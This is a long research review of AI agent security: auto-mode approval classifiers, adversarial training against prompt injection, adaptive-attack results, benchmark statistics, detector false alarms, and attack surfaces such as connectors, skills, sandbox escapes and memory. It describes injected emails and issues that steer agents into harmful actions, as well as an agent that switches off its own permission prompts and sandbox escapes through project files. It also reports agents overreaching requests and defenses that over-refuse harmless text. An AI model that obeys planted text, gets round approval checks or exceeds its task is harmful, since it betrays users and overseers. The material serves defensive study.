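### Did outside testing and real use confirm the results?

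Apollo Research attacked auto mode in a two-week trial by inserting synthetic harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protected. Apollo then tested the new version, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across the seen and unseen attacks combined, the share the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 percent.

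That total includes the attacks Anthropic had worked on, so the unseen attacks are the better test. On those, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. The improvement therefore went beyond the examples Apollo had supplied. But the attacks were synthetic, and the 7 percent doesn't measure how often auto mode fails in ordinary use or against an attacker who studies the new version.

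Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) raises the questions of when a reviewer should step in and how much context it should have, neither of which can be answered from the miss rate. A reviewer that steps in when an agent writes risky code blocks work that might have been harmless, but one that waits until the agent runs or publishes the code has fewer chances to prevent damage. More context would help the reviewer judge, but would also expose it to planted instructions. Apollo has a commercial interest in the subject because it is building its own monitoring product.

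Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, drawn from accounts that allow the company to use their data. A model graded the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

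The comparison covers only flagged sessions, which makes it hard to interpret. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 in manual mode and 300 in auto mode. By the percentages above, about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would be harmful, so auto mode would look slightly worse. Auto mode could have a higher flagging rate if, for instance, its own refusals made the systems more likely to flag a session. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. Users also choose their mode, and some may have kept manual approval for the riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

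The tester study avoids this problem because every tester faced a dangerous command, but its setting was artificial. The flagged sessions are real but may not be comparable. Auto mode did better in both, which is fair evidence that it is safer than the way most people handle prompts, but not that it is safer than careful review.

### What can a reviewer miss by reading only the command?

A person and a model can both approve a harmful command because its text looks safe. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes the standard clean-up command. In one project this deletes temporary files, but in another the same command deletes the source code and its history, because someone has written the clean-up script to do that.

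Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind and paired each with a harmless one that had the same request and command. They ran auto mode with a substitute classifier model, so the results don't measure Anthropic's own classifier. Auto mode let harm happen in 62.7 percent of the dangerous tasks. A stricter reviewing model that saw the whole conversation reduced this to 17.6 percent, but only by also blocking 61.8 percent of the harmless tasks.

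Their own system, Caper, runs the command before deciding. It works in five steps:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's container.
2. It runs the command there with the network disconnected and holds back the output.
3. It compiles a short report of what happened, such as files the command changed, secrets it read and connections it attempted.
4. A model compares the report with the user's request.
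5. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

When Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7 to 6.9 percent. Caper blocked only 2 percent of the twins, and the sandbox added about half a second to each approved command.

Caper can't take back an email or a change to a remote database, so it suits work inside a container better than work on live services. The tests didn't include an attacker who adapted to the defence, for instance by writing code that does nothing harmful until the trial run is over. Because Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and the 102 tasks, others need to repeat the comparison.

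Some harmful actions never reach auto mode's classifier. In the test by Ji and colleagues, 36.8 percent of the actions that changed something were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check. When a command-line tool for cleaning up was unavailable, agents often instead edited the files that recorded the system's state, which could have the same effect. Version control lets a developer undo such an edit, but that helps little if other software has already acted on it. When these edits are counted, auto mode missed 81 percent of the actions that went too far.

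### Can a model know what the user wants?

Wang and colleagues argue that approval must ultimately rest with people, because only users can say what they intended. A request such as "fix this bug" doesn't specify whether the agent may change a shared library or restart a server. The answer may depend on facts the user never wrote down, such as a colleague's deadline or a missing backup. A more capable model could guess better, but it would still lack those facts. They also object that a judge model can be manipulated in the same way as the agent it judges, and that improving both models doesn't remove this risk.

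NVIDIA's testers support the second objection, reporting that attackers routinely mislead models that act as judges. Auto mode partly addresses this by hiding tool output from the classifier. An attacker then has to trick the agent into an action that looks acceptable to the classifier, which never saw the planted text. This makes manipulation harder, but the attacker can still influence the command that the classifier reads. An outside evaluation commissioned by Anthropic recorded no successful injections in auto mode, but Anthropic's newest models resisted nearly all injections without auto mode, so the result is little evidence of how well the classifier works.

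The argument about missing information is stronger, and Anthropic's own analysis supports it. In most of the misses its engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to overwrite the branch's history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Changes to the prompt hadn't fixed this without doing more harm than good. The high miss rate that Ji and colleagues found with vague requests fits the same explanation.

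But a person who has the missing information may not use it. In Anthropic's study, testers approved commands that no plausible goal could justify. The study tested whether people recognise an obvious danger, not whether they know what they want, so it doesn't refute Wang and colleagues. It does undermine the assumption that a user who clicks "approve" wants the action.

In Yan's experiment, 88 percent of the participants who approved each action individually let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to. Only 21 percent let it post publicly that the user was travelling, and roughly a third accepted $12 travel insurance. Yan counts all of these as overreach, but some participants may have wanted the insurance, which makes it hard to separate deliberate approvals from lapses. No model could have predicted from the original request which participants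 would accept it.

Users could instead state their intentions in advance, which Wang and colleagues consider more reliable than having a model infer them. In Yan's experiment, a third group wrote four standing rules, one each for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never". Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was running, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching requests referred to them. They blocked less overreach than people who had written no rules. Every private-data request in the simulation went beyond the task, so choosing "never" would not have interfered with the task, yet only 10 of 35 participants chose it. They didn't know this when they wrote the rule, and people who set permissions for an agent's future work also don't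 know which requests will go beyond the task.

### Who should have the last word?

A model can send an agent's suspicious actions to a person to decide, or it can block them itself and involve the person only when the agent gets stuck. Claude Code's auto mode mostly does the second. Yan tested the first on another group of participants. The model let eight of the 18 actions through and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. Participants still approved those seven 46 percent of the time.

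In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, auto mode stops about eight of the 10 dangerous ones. If it sent the 48 actions it flags to people who approved dangerous ones at the same 46 percent rate, five or six dangerous actions would get through instead of one or two. In return, people could immediately approve many of the 40 harmless actions it flags. A good detector can therefore lose much of its value if a hurried person can overrule it with one click, though the calculation is only a rough guide because it mixes small purchases with shell commands.

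*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with each request, and finds that escalating more actions to the reviewer can make a system less safe. This result comes from a theoretical model rather than from observing people, but it agrees with the fall from 17 to 5 percent among Anthropic's testers.

A team can limit the number of approval requests by deciding in advance which steps need a person's approval. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes agents that help researchers run scientific computations. The agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder. They must also ask before submitting a computation, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. Ordinary software decides when to ask, so a planted instruction can't suppress a request.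 However, the user can turn off all requests by selecting the fully automatic mode.

People also seem more willing to think about steps like these. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77 percent said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely than other requests. Since users already reject many plans, some of the missing information could come out before the work starts. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model look for ambiguities in the request and ask about them at that stage. "Should I delete the old branches on the shared server too?" is easier to answer then than a request to approve a deletion command in the middle of another job. But a plan can't cover what the agent discovers later, so some questions will still come up during the run, possibly at night when nobody is there to answer.

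For most actions, the better default is to let a model refuse, within limits that ordinary software enforces, and to ask the user to review only plans and a few serious steps. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems personally. Its tester study doesn't necessarily undercut that advice, because a developer examining one rare change to a system they are responsible for is in a different position from a paid tester facing the fiftieth prompt of the day. None of these studies measured how much that developer would catch.

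## How far can a model be trained to resist planted instructions?

Sandboxes, policies and reviewers limit what an agent can do once a planted instruction has misled it. Developers also try to make the model harder to mislead. In adversarial training, they attack the model, collect the attacks that work and train it to resist them. Resistance matters most for agents that are hard to confine, such as one that works in a browser where the user is logged in to email and a bank.

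### OpenAI's hardening loop for Atlas

ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. In its agent mode, a model reads pages, clicks and types as the user would. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a security update that the company shipped that December, after its own automated testing had found a new class of prompt injections. The testing and the repairs form a loop:

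1. An attacker model looks for a way to make the browser agent do something harmful, such as sending an email or moving money, and drafts a text to plant.
2. It sends the draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as if it had come across the text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker uses the record to revise the draft, and repeats this several times before submitting a final version.
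4. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, makes the attacker better at finding attacks that succeed.
5. OpenAI trains new versions of the browser agent against the attacker, giving priority to attacks that currently work.
6. Engineers also use the records to improve safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring and the safety instructions in its prompt.

In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI reports that the attacker could steer the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies OpenAI's human red team had missed.

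OpenAI expects to stay ahead of outside attackers because it can see reasoning that it hides from the public, knows its own defences and has a lot of computing power. Its own attacker also improves whenever the underlying models do. The company hopes these advantages will make attacks steadily harder and more expensive.

OpenAI nevertheless writes that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Attackers will adapt, and an agent may meet hostile text in any email, calendar invitation, shared document or web page. Training also can't easily provide a deterministic guarantee. OpenAI therefore advises users to keep the agent logged out where possible, give it narrow instructions and check its confirmation requests. Fortune (2025) reported a warning from Brave, which makes a competing browser, that indirect prompt injection threatens all AI-powered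 browsers.

OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

### From Atlas to GPT-Red

By July 2026, OpenAI had a much larger version of the attacker. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training it by self-play, in which the attacker and a varied group of defending models learn at the same time. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new attacks to earn its reward. The training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs.

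In each round, the attacker may change one thing the defender will read, such as a search result or a downloaded report. It can't change privileged files, including the user's standing instructions, and an attack that breaks the rules earns no reward. The defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and for completing the user's task. Without the reward for completing the task, a model could learn to resist every attack by refusing to work.

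OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that its automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of the scenarios in a copy of a public red-teaming contest, compared with 13 percent for human attackers. After practising on a simulation, the attacker also got a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

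OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol. The finished model failed on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections. One class of direct attack that had worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95 percent of the time now worked less than 10 percent of the time. That is a large improvement, but a rate near 10 percent would still be high for a kind of attack the developers already knew about.

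The 0.05 percent figure is little evidence of how well an agent that reads web pages would resist attacks, because that agent mainly faces indirect injection. GPT-Red also supplied attacks for both the training and the test. The test used environments that OpenAI had kept out of the training, but another attacker might try attacks that GPT-Red did not.

According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported that the newer GPT-6 Sol was 99.99 percent robust to direct injection and 97.13 percent robust to indirect injection, so nearly three in 100 indirect attacks still succeeded. OpenAI's overall view has changed little since the Atlas post. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

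### Why can more attacks produce a weaker defence?

A model can learn only from the attacks in its training, and thousands of attacks may be variations on a few tricks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment on this problem by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They ran two published attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

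| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked after training, worst case | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

PISmith found far more attacks than the other tool but produced a weaker defence. With only 40 test tasks, chance could explain part of the difference, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups the researchers tried. They attribute it at least partly to repetition among the attacks. Both tools check for variety, but the checks compare wording, so a tool can pass them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

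The team's system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for a technique it hasn't used before. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5 percent of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10 percent of the 40 test tasks, which the team had chosen because simple attacks already worked on them. Qwen3-4B completed 64.95 percent of ordinary tasks after the training, compared with 61.86 percent before.

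OpenAI also worries about repetition, and trains GPT-Red against many different defenders partly to prevent it. The Waterloo experiment used small models, so it can't show whether OpenAI has succeeded, but it does show that a vendor's count of successful attacks is a poor measure of the quality of its training.

### What do zero successes in 720 attempts show?

The best-known recent score comes from an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from the testing firm Trajectory Labs in July 2026. The firm wrote 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, did not show them to Anthropic, and ran each one 10 times per model and mode. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

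| Model and mode | Success rate | Implied successes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% for each | 0 of 720 for each |
| Latest Claude models, no added safeguards | 0.09% on average | 2 of 2,160, if these are the same three models |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with Full Access | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful check on OpenAI's own figures. The model almost never failed against GPT-Red's direct injections, but it failed on nearly a fifth of these indirect ones when no reviewer was present. Auto-review prevented about 70 percent of the attacks that succeeded without it. Auto mode contributed little to the Claude models' resistance.

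The true success rate of an attack can be above zero even if every test attempt failed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, so statisticians use 3/*n* as an upper bound on the true rate with 95 percent confidence. For 720 attempts, the bound is about 0.4 percent. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have about a one in three chance of succeeding at least once.

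But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run 10 times each. If a model reacts to a given scenario the same way every time, the repeat runs add no information. Only the 72 scenarios would then count as independent, and the bound would rise to about 4 percent.

Results for an older model suggest that outcomes do cluster in this way. According to The Decoder, attacks in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 percent with 10 and 63 percent with 100. If every attempt had been independent, the rate would have been about 38 percent after 10 attempts and over 99 percent after 100. Evidently, some scenarios were hard to break even with repeated attempts, while others were easy. The right bound for the Trajectory Labs result is therefore between 0.4 and 4 percent, and 72 is a better measure of the amount of evidence than 720.

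The comparison between companies also has limits. Trajectory Labs used attacks optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that its results did not include. This might have made the test harder for the newer Claude models if they share its weaknesses, or easier if Anthropic had since fixed them. The firm also connected every model to the same browser tools, which it built itself, so the test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out.

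Both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test, which nobody had tailored to the models. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger later designed an attack for Claude Code in auto mode, which succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 percent of a small number of attempts. The attack didn't tell the model to do anything harmful, so a model trained to reject planted instructions would have had nothing to reject.

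### Why do adaptive attacks matter?

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed or adjusted for the particular defence they face. These attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had found success rates near zero for most of them.

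In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly generates a batch of candidate texts, tests them on the protected system, scores the results and uses the best to produce the next batch. Some versions train the attacking model with reinforcement learning, while others mutate promising texts. The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist planted instructions, let through 2 percent of the fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, but an adaptive search for attacks succeeded in 96 percent of cases. Against two defences that rely on prompting, the search raised the attack success rate from as little as 1 percent to above 95 percent. One of these defences marks which text the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. MELON, another defence, runs the agent a second time without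 the user's request and checks for tool calls that still appear. The search succeeded against it 76 percent of the time without information about how MELON works, and 95 percent of the time with that information.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed collection of attacks doesn't generalise. In earlier research on image recognition, training gave meaningful protection only when developers kept optimising new attacks against the model as it learned, and even then only against the kinds of attack they had used. OpenAI's loop follows that principle, so there is good reason to expect it to work better than the training-based defences in this study, but its protection is still limited to the kinds of attack used in training.

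Researchers still often test defences against weaker attacks. A review of prompt injection research by Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 attack papers used automated optimisation, while work on defences continued to rely mainly on handwritten templates.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Their attacker had many tries at each task, ample computing power and, in some tests, the detector's confidence score, so the 90 percent figures don't mean that nine out of ten malicious emails would succeed.

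*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in its final reply. Every model failed at least sometimes. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

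Even the lowest success rate is about one in 200 attempts. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked. However, they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger, advantages that a real attacker would often lack. The organisers therefore describe the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in daily use.

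Anyone can buy access to a commercial agent and practise attacks on their own account, much as GPT-Red practised on a simulated vending machine. Limiting attempts against one customer doesn't prevent this, even though an attacker may get only one chance to send that customer a particular email before someone notices.

Automated attackers are also improving. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that human contestants together broke every case in a selected set, while automated search broke 69 percent. In OpenAI's 2026 test, GPT-Red did far better than people. The two tests used different targets and rules, and OpenAI ran the second itself. Still, a defence that has held up only against human testers now looks less well tested than it did a year ago.

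### How do the newest models compare?

Developers' scores are hard to compare because each company chooses its own tests. VentureBeat found that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8 used Gray Swan's tests and an internal set of 129 browser environments, while OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 used an internal test of connected services.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives every model the same tests and keeps the questions private so that they don't end up in training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that an attacker succeeded within 15 attacks in 2.3 percent of cases for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was at the other end, at 94.3 percent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7 percent for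 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is also open-weight.

The older Claude Opus 4.5 followed planted instructions within 10 attempts in about a third of cases on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, and it did better than its rivals. The tests differ, so nobody can calculate the exact improvement, but the best models have almost certainly become much harder to mislead. The gap between models now matters more than the general trend. A company that switches from a leading commercial model to an open-weight one to save money may lose most of this protection, even if it changes nothing else in its agent.

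PromptArmor's benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider it tested. Its scenarios are long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor calls it the only known benchmark to have broken Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan's 2.5 percent attack success rate against that model contradicts this. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and uses the benchmark's high success rates as a selling point, so the results are better evidence that successful attacks exist than of how common they would be.

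### When do defences reject harmless text?

A defence can get a low attack success rate by rejecting anything that looks suspicious. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested this on small open-weight models with two training methods, StruQ and SecAlign. They put two unrelated, harmless questions in one prompt. Before training, Llama 3 refused the second question in 4 percent of prompts drawn from a general knowledge test. After StruQ training, that rose to 90 percent, while the model refused the first question in only 6 percent.

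The model probably learned to distrust text that comes late in the prompt, regardless of its content, because attacks in the training data tend to come there. This would be a serious problem in an agent, because everything it reads with its tools comes after the user's request.

Li and colleagues also tested detectors, separate models that screen text before the main model sees it. They measured how often each one rejected ordinary harmless prompts, harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, and the same prompts with those words removed.

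| Detector | Ordinary prompts rejected | Prompts with trigger words rejected | Same prompts without the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The researchers attribute rises of up to 50 percentage points to trigger words, but that figure comes from comparing two different sets of prompts. The last two columns are a fairer test because they show results for the same prompts with and without the words. The largest effect in those columns is 30 points, for ProtectAI. Lakera Guard still rejected almost half of the prompts without the words, so something else about the prompts must have caused those rejections.

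Even the lowest of these error rates adds up when an agent reads many documents. If a detector wrongly rejected 7.4 percent of harmless documents, an agent that read 20 of them would lose at least one about 79 percent of the time. These detectors date from around 2024, and newer ones may do better.

A defense's usefulness also depends on what it does after detecting an attack. PromptGuard discards the whole document, including any information the user needed. In the Waterloo team's tests, it blocked slightly more attacks of one kind than PIPETTE did, but the agent completed only 16.19 percent of the users' tasks, according to Help Net Security. In Anthropic's auto mode, the detector instead passes on suspicious content and adds a warning to the agent's prompt, so a false alarm does little to disrupt the user's task. However, the attacker's text still reaches the agent, which has to heed the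 warning.

An agent that refuses to open any attachment would get an excellent score on attack tests, so buyers need to know how often a model refuses unnecessarily to interpret a low attack success rate. OpenAI says that it tested GPT-5.6 for general ability and unnecessary refusals, and that normal capabilities were unaffected, but it didn't publish the refusal rates with that announcement.

Detectors are not reliable against a determined attacker either. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors with an adaptive search, which beat three of them more than 90 percent of the time and the fourth 71 percent of the time. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also reject many real messages. The researchers still consider detectors worth having as one layer of defense, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated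 attacks.

### Do rules outside the model hold up better?

Deterministic controls should be harder to beat by rewording an attack, but few researchers have tested this with adaptive attacks. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) did so for the policy engine Progent in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. With a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, Progent cut the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. An attack tailored to Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6 percent of the time. The team used only one handwritten template and no automated search, so this was a much weaker test than the one that broke the other 12 defences.

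A larger experiment seems to give a clearer answer. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid three secrets in a chatbot's instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them through the chat. Five defences that depended on a model's judgement seemed fairly strong after 25 rounds of 10 attacks, but all five failed within 300 rounds. Rules telling the model to keep the secrets failed in round 49, and an instruction to rank the system prompt above the user's messages failed in round 247. The failures came suddenly after long periods with almost no leaks, so a short test would have missed them.

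The researchers recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks when they used a filter that blocked any reply containing text from the chatbot's instructions, either alone or with the other defences. But they counted a leak only if a secret or a passage from the instructions appeared word for word, which is almost exactly what the filter blocks. A reply that spelled a secret backwards could have passed the filter without counting as a leak, so the result shows only that the filter stopped word-for-word leaks.

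The team, whose company sells security testing, concludes that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, although its data are less clear-cut. When the researchers combined all the defences except the filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted something, but none obtained a secret. Weak defences can therefore be useful together, though an attacker who continued past 500 rounds might still have broken through.

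## Why does a hardened agent become exposed again?

A security test covers an agent as it was when tested. Afterwards, the team connects the agent to another service, a user installs an extension, and the vendor ships a new version. Each change can enlarge the attack surface, which is the points where an attacker can influence a system or take data from it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, map this surface for Perplexity, whose agents serve millions of users and thousands of companies. The paper began as Perplexity's reply to CAISI's request for information. The surface includes the descriptions a model uses to choose a tool, the places where tools run, the web pages an agent reads, the messages and folders that agents share, third-party plugins and skills, memory, and hosting. Li, Zhang and colleagues warn that each extra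 tool or connector increases the number of possible chains of action, and that errors then spread faster. They give no counts of attacks or failures, so the paper shows where exposure can grow but not how often attackers exploit it.

### How many leak paths does one connector add?

Suppose a company's agent can read private data in a mailbox, a file store and a customer database. It takes in untrusted content from incoming email, web pages, shared documents and support tickets, and it can send data out by email or web request. To steal data, an attacker needs one private source, one source of untrusted content and one way to send data out. For example, an instruction planted in a support ticket could make the agent copy customer records and email them to a stranger. There are 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 such combinations.

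The company then connects its chat service, which holds private conversations, carries messages from outside guests and lets the agent post. The number of paths rises from 24 to 4 × 5 × 3 = 60, so the connector has added 36. A connector with only one of these properties adds far fewer. For example, a read-only feed of public news would have brought the total to 3 × 5 × 2 = 30.

The count includes every combination, although existing controls may block many of them. If a mail server delivers the agent's messages only to colleagues, the 20 paths that end in an email no longer lead directly to a stranger. The count also gives a path to the lunch menu the same weight as a path to the payroll. In other ways it is too low, because it leaves out longer routes, such as an instruction that stays in memory or passes through a second agent, and harm that involves no leak, such as deletion. The count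 therefore helps estimate how quickly the work of reviewing paths grows, but it is a poor measure of the chance of a theft.

### Connectors and skills

A connector can influence an agent before the agent ever calls it, because the harness puts the connector's description in the prompt so the model can decide when to call it. An attacker who controls the description can plant instructions there. Sandboxing the connector doesn't prevent this, because the model reads the instructions even if the connector never runs. Approval at installation isn't enough either, because the operator of a remote server can change the description later.

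Adding a connector also gives the agent whatever access the connector has. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes an attack through a GitHub connector that held a token for a developer's repositories. An instruction planted in an issue, which is a public bug report, led the agent to read private data that the token gave access to. The file limits on the developer's laptop had no effect on files stored on GitHub.

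According to Li and colleagues, MCP's security provisions mostly concern authentication and secure transport, and don't settle what one agent may delegate to another. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers used to assume agents would make almost all their tool calls through MCP, which would have given a policy engine one place to check them. Newer agents increasingly call tools directly, and an engine that checks only MCP traffic never receives those calls.

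Skills are written instructions, sometimes with programs attached, that teach an agent to do a kind of task. Marketplaces offer over a million of them for agents like OpenClaw, and in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds that were malicious. A conventional scanner can examine the attached programs, but the harmful part may be the instructions. Reading the instructions isn't enough to tell whether a skill is harmful, because the model chooses which tools to use when it runs. Pirch and colleagues explain that the same skill can produce different tool calls with a different model or conversation.

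OpenClaw runs plugins inside its main process, with that process's privileges, so limits on the agent's individual tools don't contain them. McKerchar advises companies to stop agents from installing plugins and MCP servers by themselves. Otherwise, a malicious instruction that would have affected only one conversation can lead the agent to install the attacker's software, which remains after the conversation ends.

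### Project files that other programs run

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Pillar Security presented seven ways in which coding agents had escaped their sandboxes. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) had described them in July. The escapes affected Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, Google's coding environment. In almost every case, the agent wrote only what it had permission to write, and trusted software outside the sandbox later acted on that output with the user's normal access.

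| What failed | Findings | Products | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside programs ran or loaded project files that the agent could change | 4 | Cursor (3), Antigravity (1) | Cursor fixed its three; Google downgraded the other |
| The sandbox allowed every operation that its developers had not thought to forbid | 1 | Antigravity | Google downgraded it |
| A list of safe commands checked the command's name but not its options | 1 | Codex | OpenAI fixed it and paid a reward |
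| The agent could reach a privileged background service outside the sandbox | 1 | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Fixed |

Google judged both Antigravity findings hard to exploit and did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

The first row shows why a write limit is weaker than it looks. Code editors inspect projects automatically, and an extension may run a file from the project just to find out which version of Python it uses. If the agent has edited that file, the extension runs the agent's code, but the harness registers only a permitted edit. Teams can protect known configuration files, but in one of the Cursor cases the rules protected Git's data by its usual folder name, and Git accepts other names. A complete list would also have to cover every file that any program on the computer might execute,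 so a developer who installs a new editor extension can expose an agent without changing the agent.

Approval can fail in the same way. In 2025, GitHub Copilot could write to a settings file that controlled whether it had to ask for permission. A planted instruction could make it turn off the permission prompts, and later commands would then run without approval. Maloyan and Namiot report that Microsoft fixed this in August 2025 by requiring the user to turn on automatic approval explicitly.

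Pillar sells software that monitors these handoffs, and the seven cases are its own demonstrations. Google's objection also has some merit, because an attacker first has to get a developer to trust a poisoned project. That is unlikely at a company whose staff open only their own code, but many programmers download other people's projects every week.

Much the same mistakes seem to come back whenever another company builds a coding agent. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Elad Meged of Novee Security stole secrets from the vendors' own repositories while their agents ran with default settings. Slides for Black Hat's *BadVibes* (2026) list at least 21 command-injection flaws across at least 11 coding products. Claude Code and Amazon's Kiro had four each. Only two of those eight had CVE numbers, so customers often have no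 public record to check.

### Memory and sub-agents

Memory weakens any control that relies on each session starting afresh. Meta's Rule of Two, for example, limits the properties an agent may combine in one session. A team could comply by letting the agent read the web in one session and open internal systems in the next. But if the agent saves notes from the first session, they can carry text from the web into the second. The team would have to clear the memory or treat it as untrusted input.

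McKerchar describes planted instructions that spread to different extents. They can persist in one agent's memory, pass to another agent in a message, or reach any agent that reads the same database, possibly at a different company. McKerchar recommends logging every write to memory as a security event, because no automated tool reliably recognises a poisoned entry. In tests by Pirch and colleagues, a malicious skill could write directly into the memory of all three agents to which the test applied.

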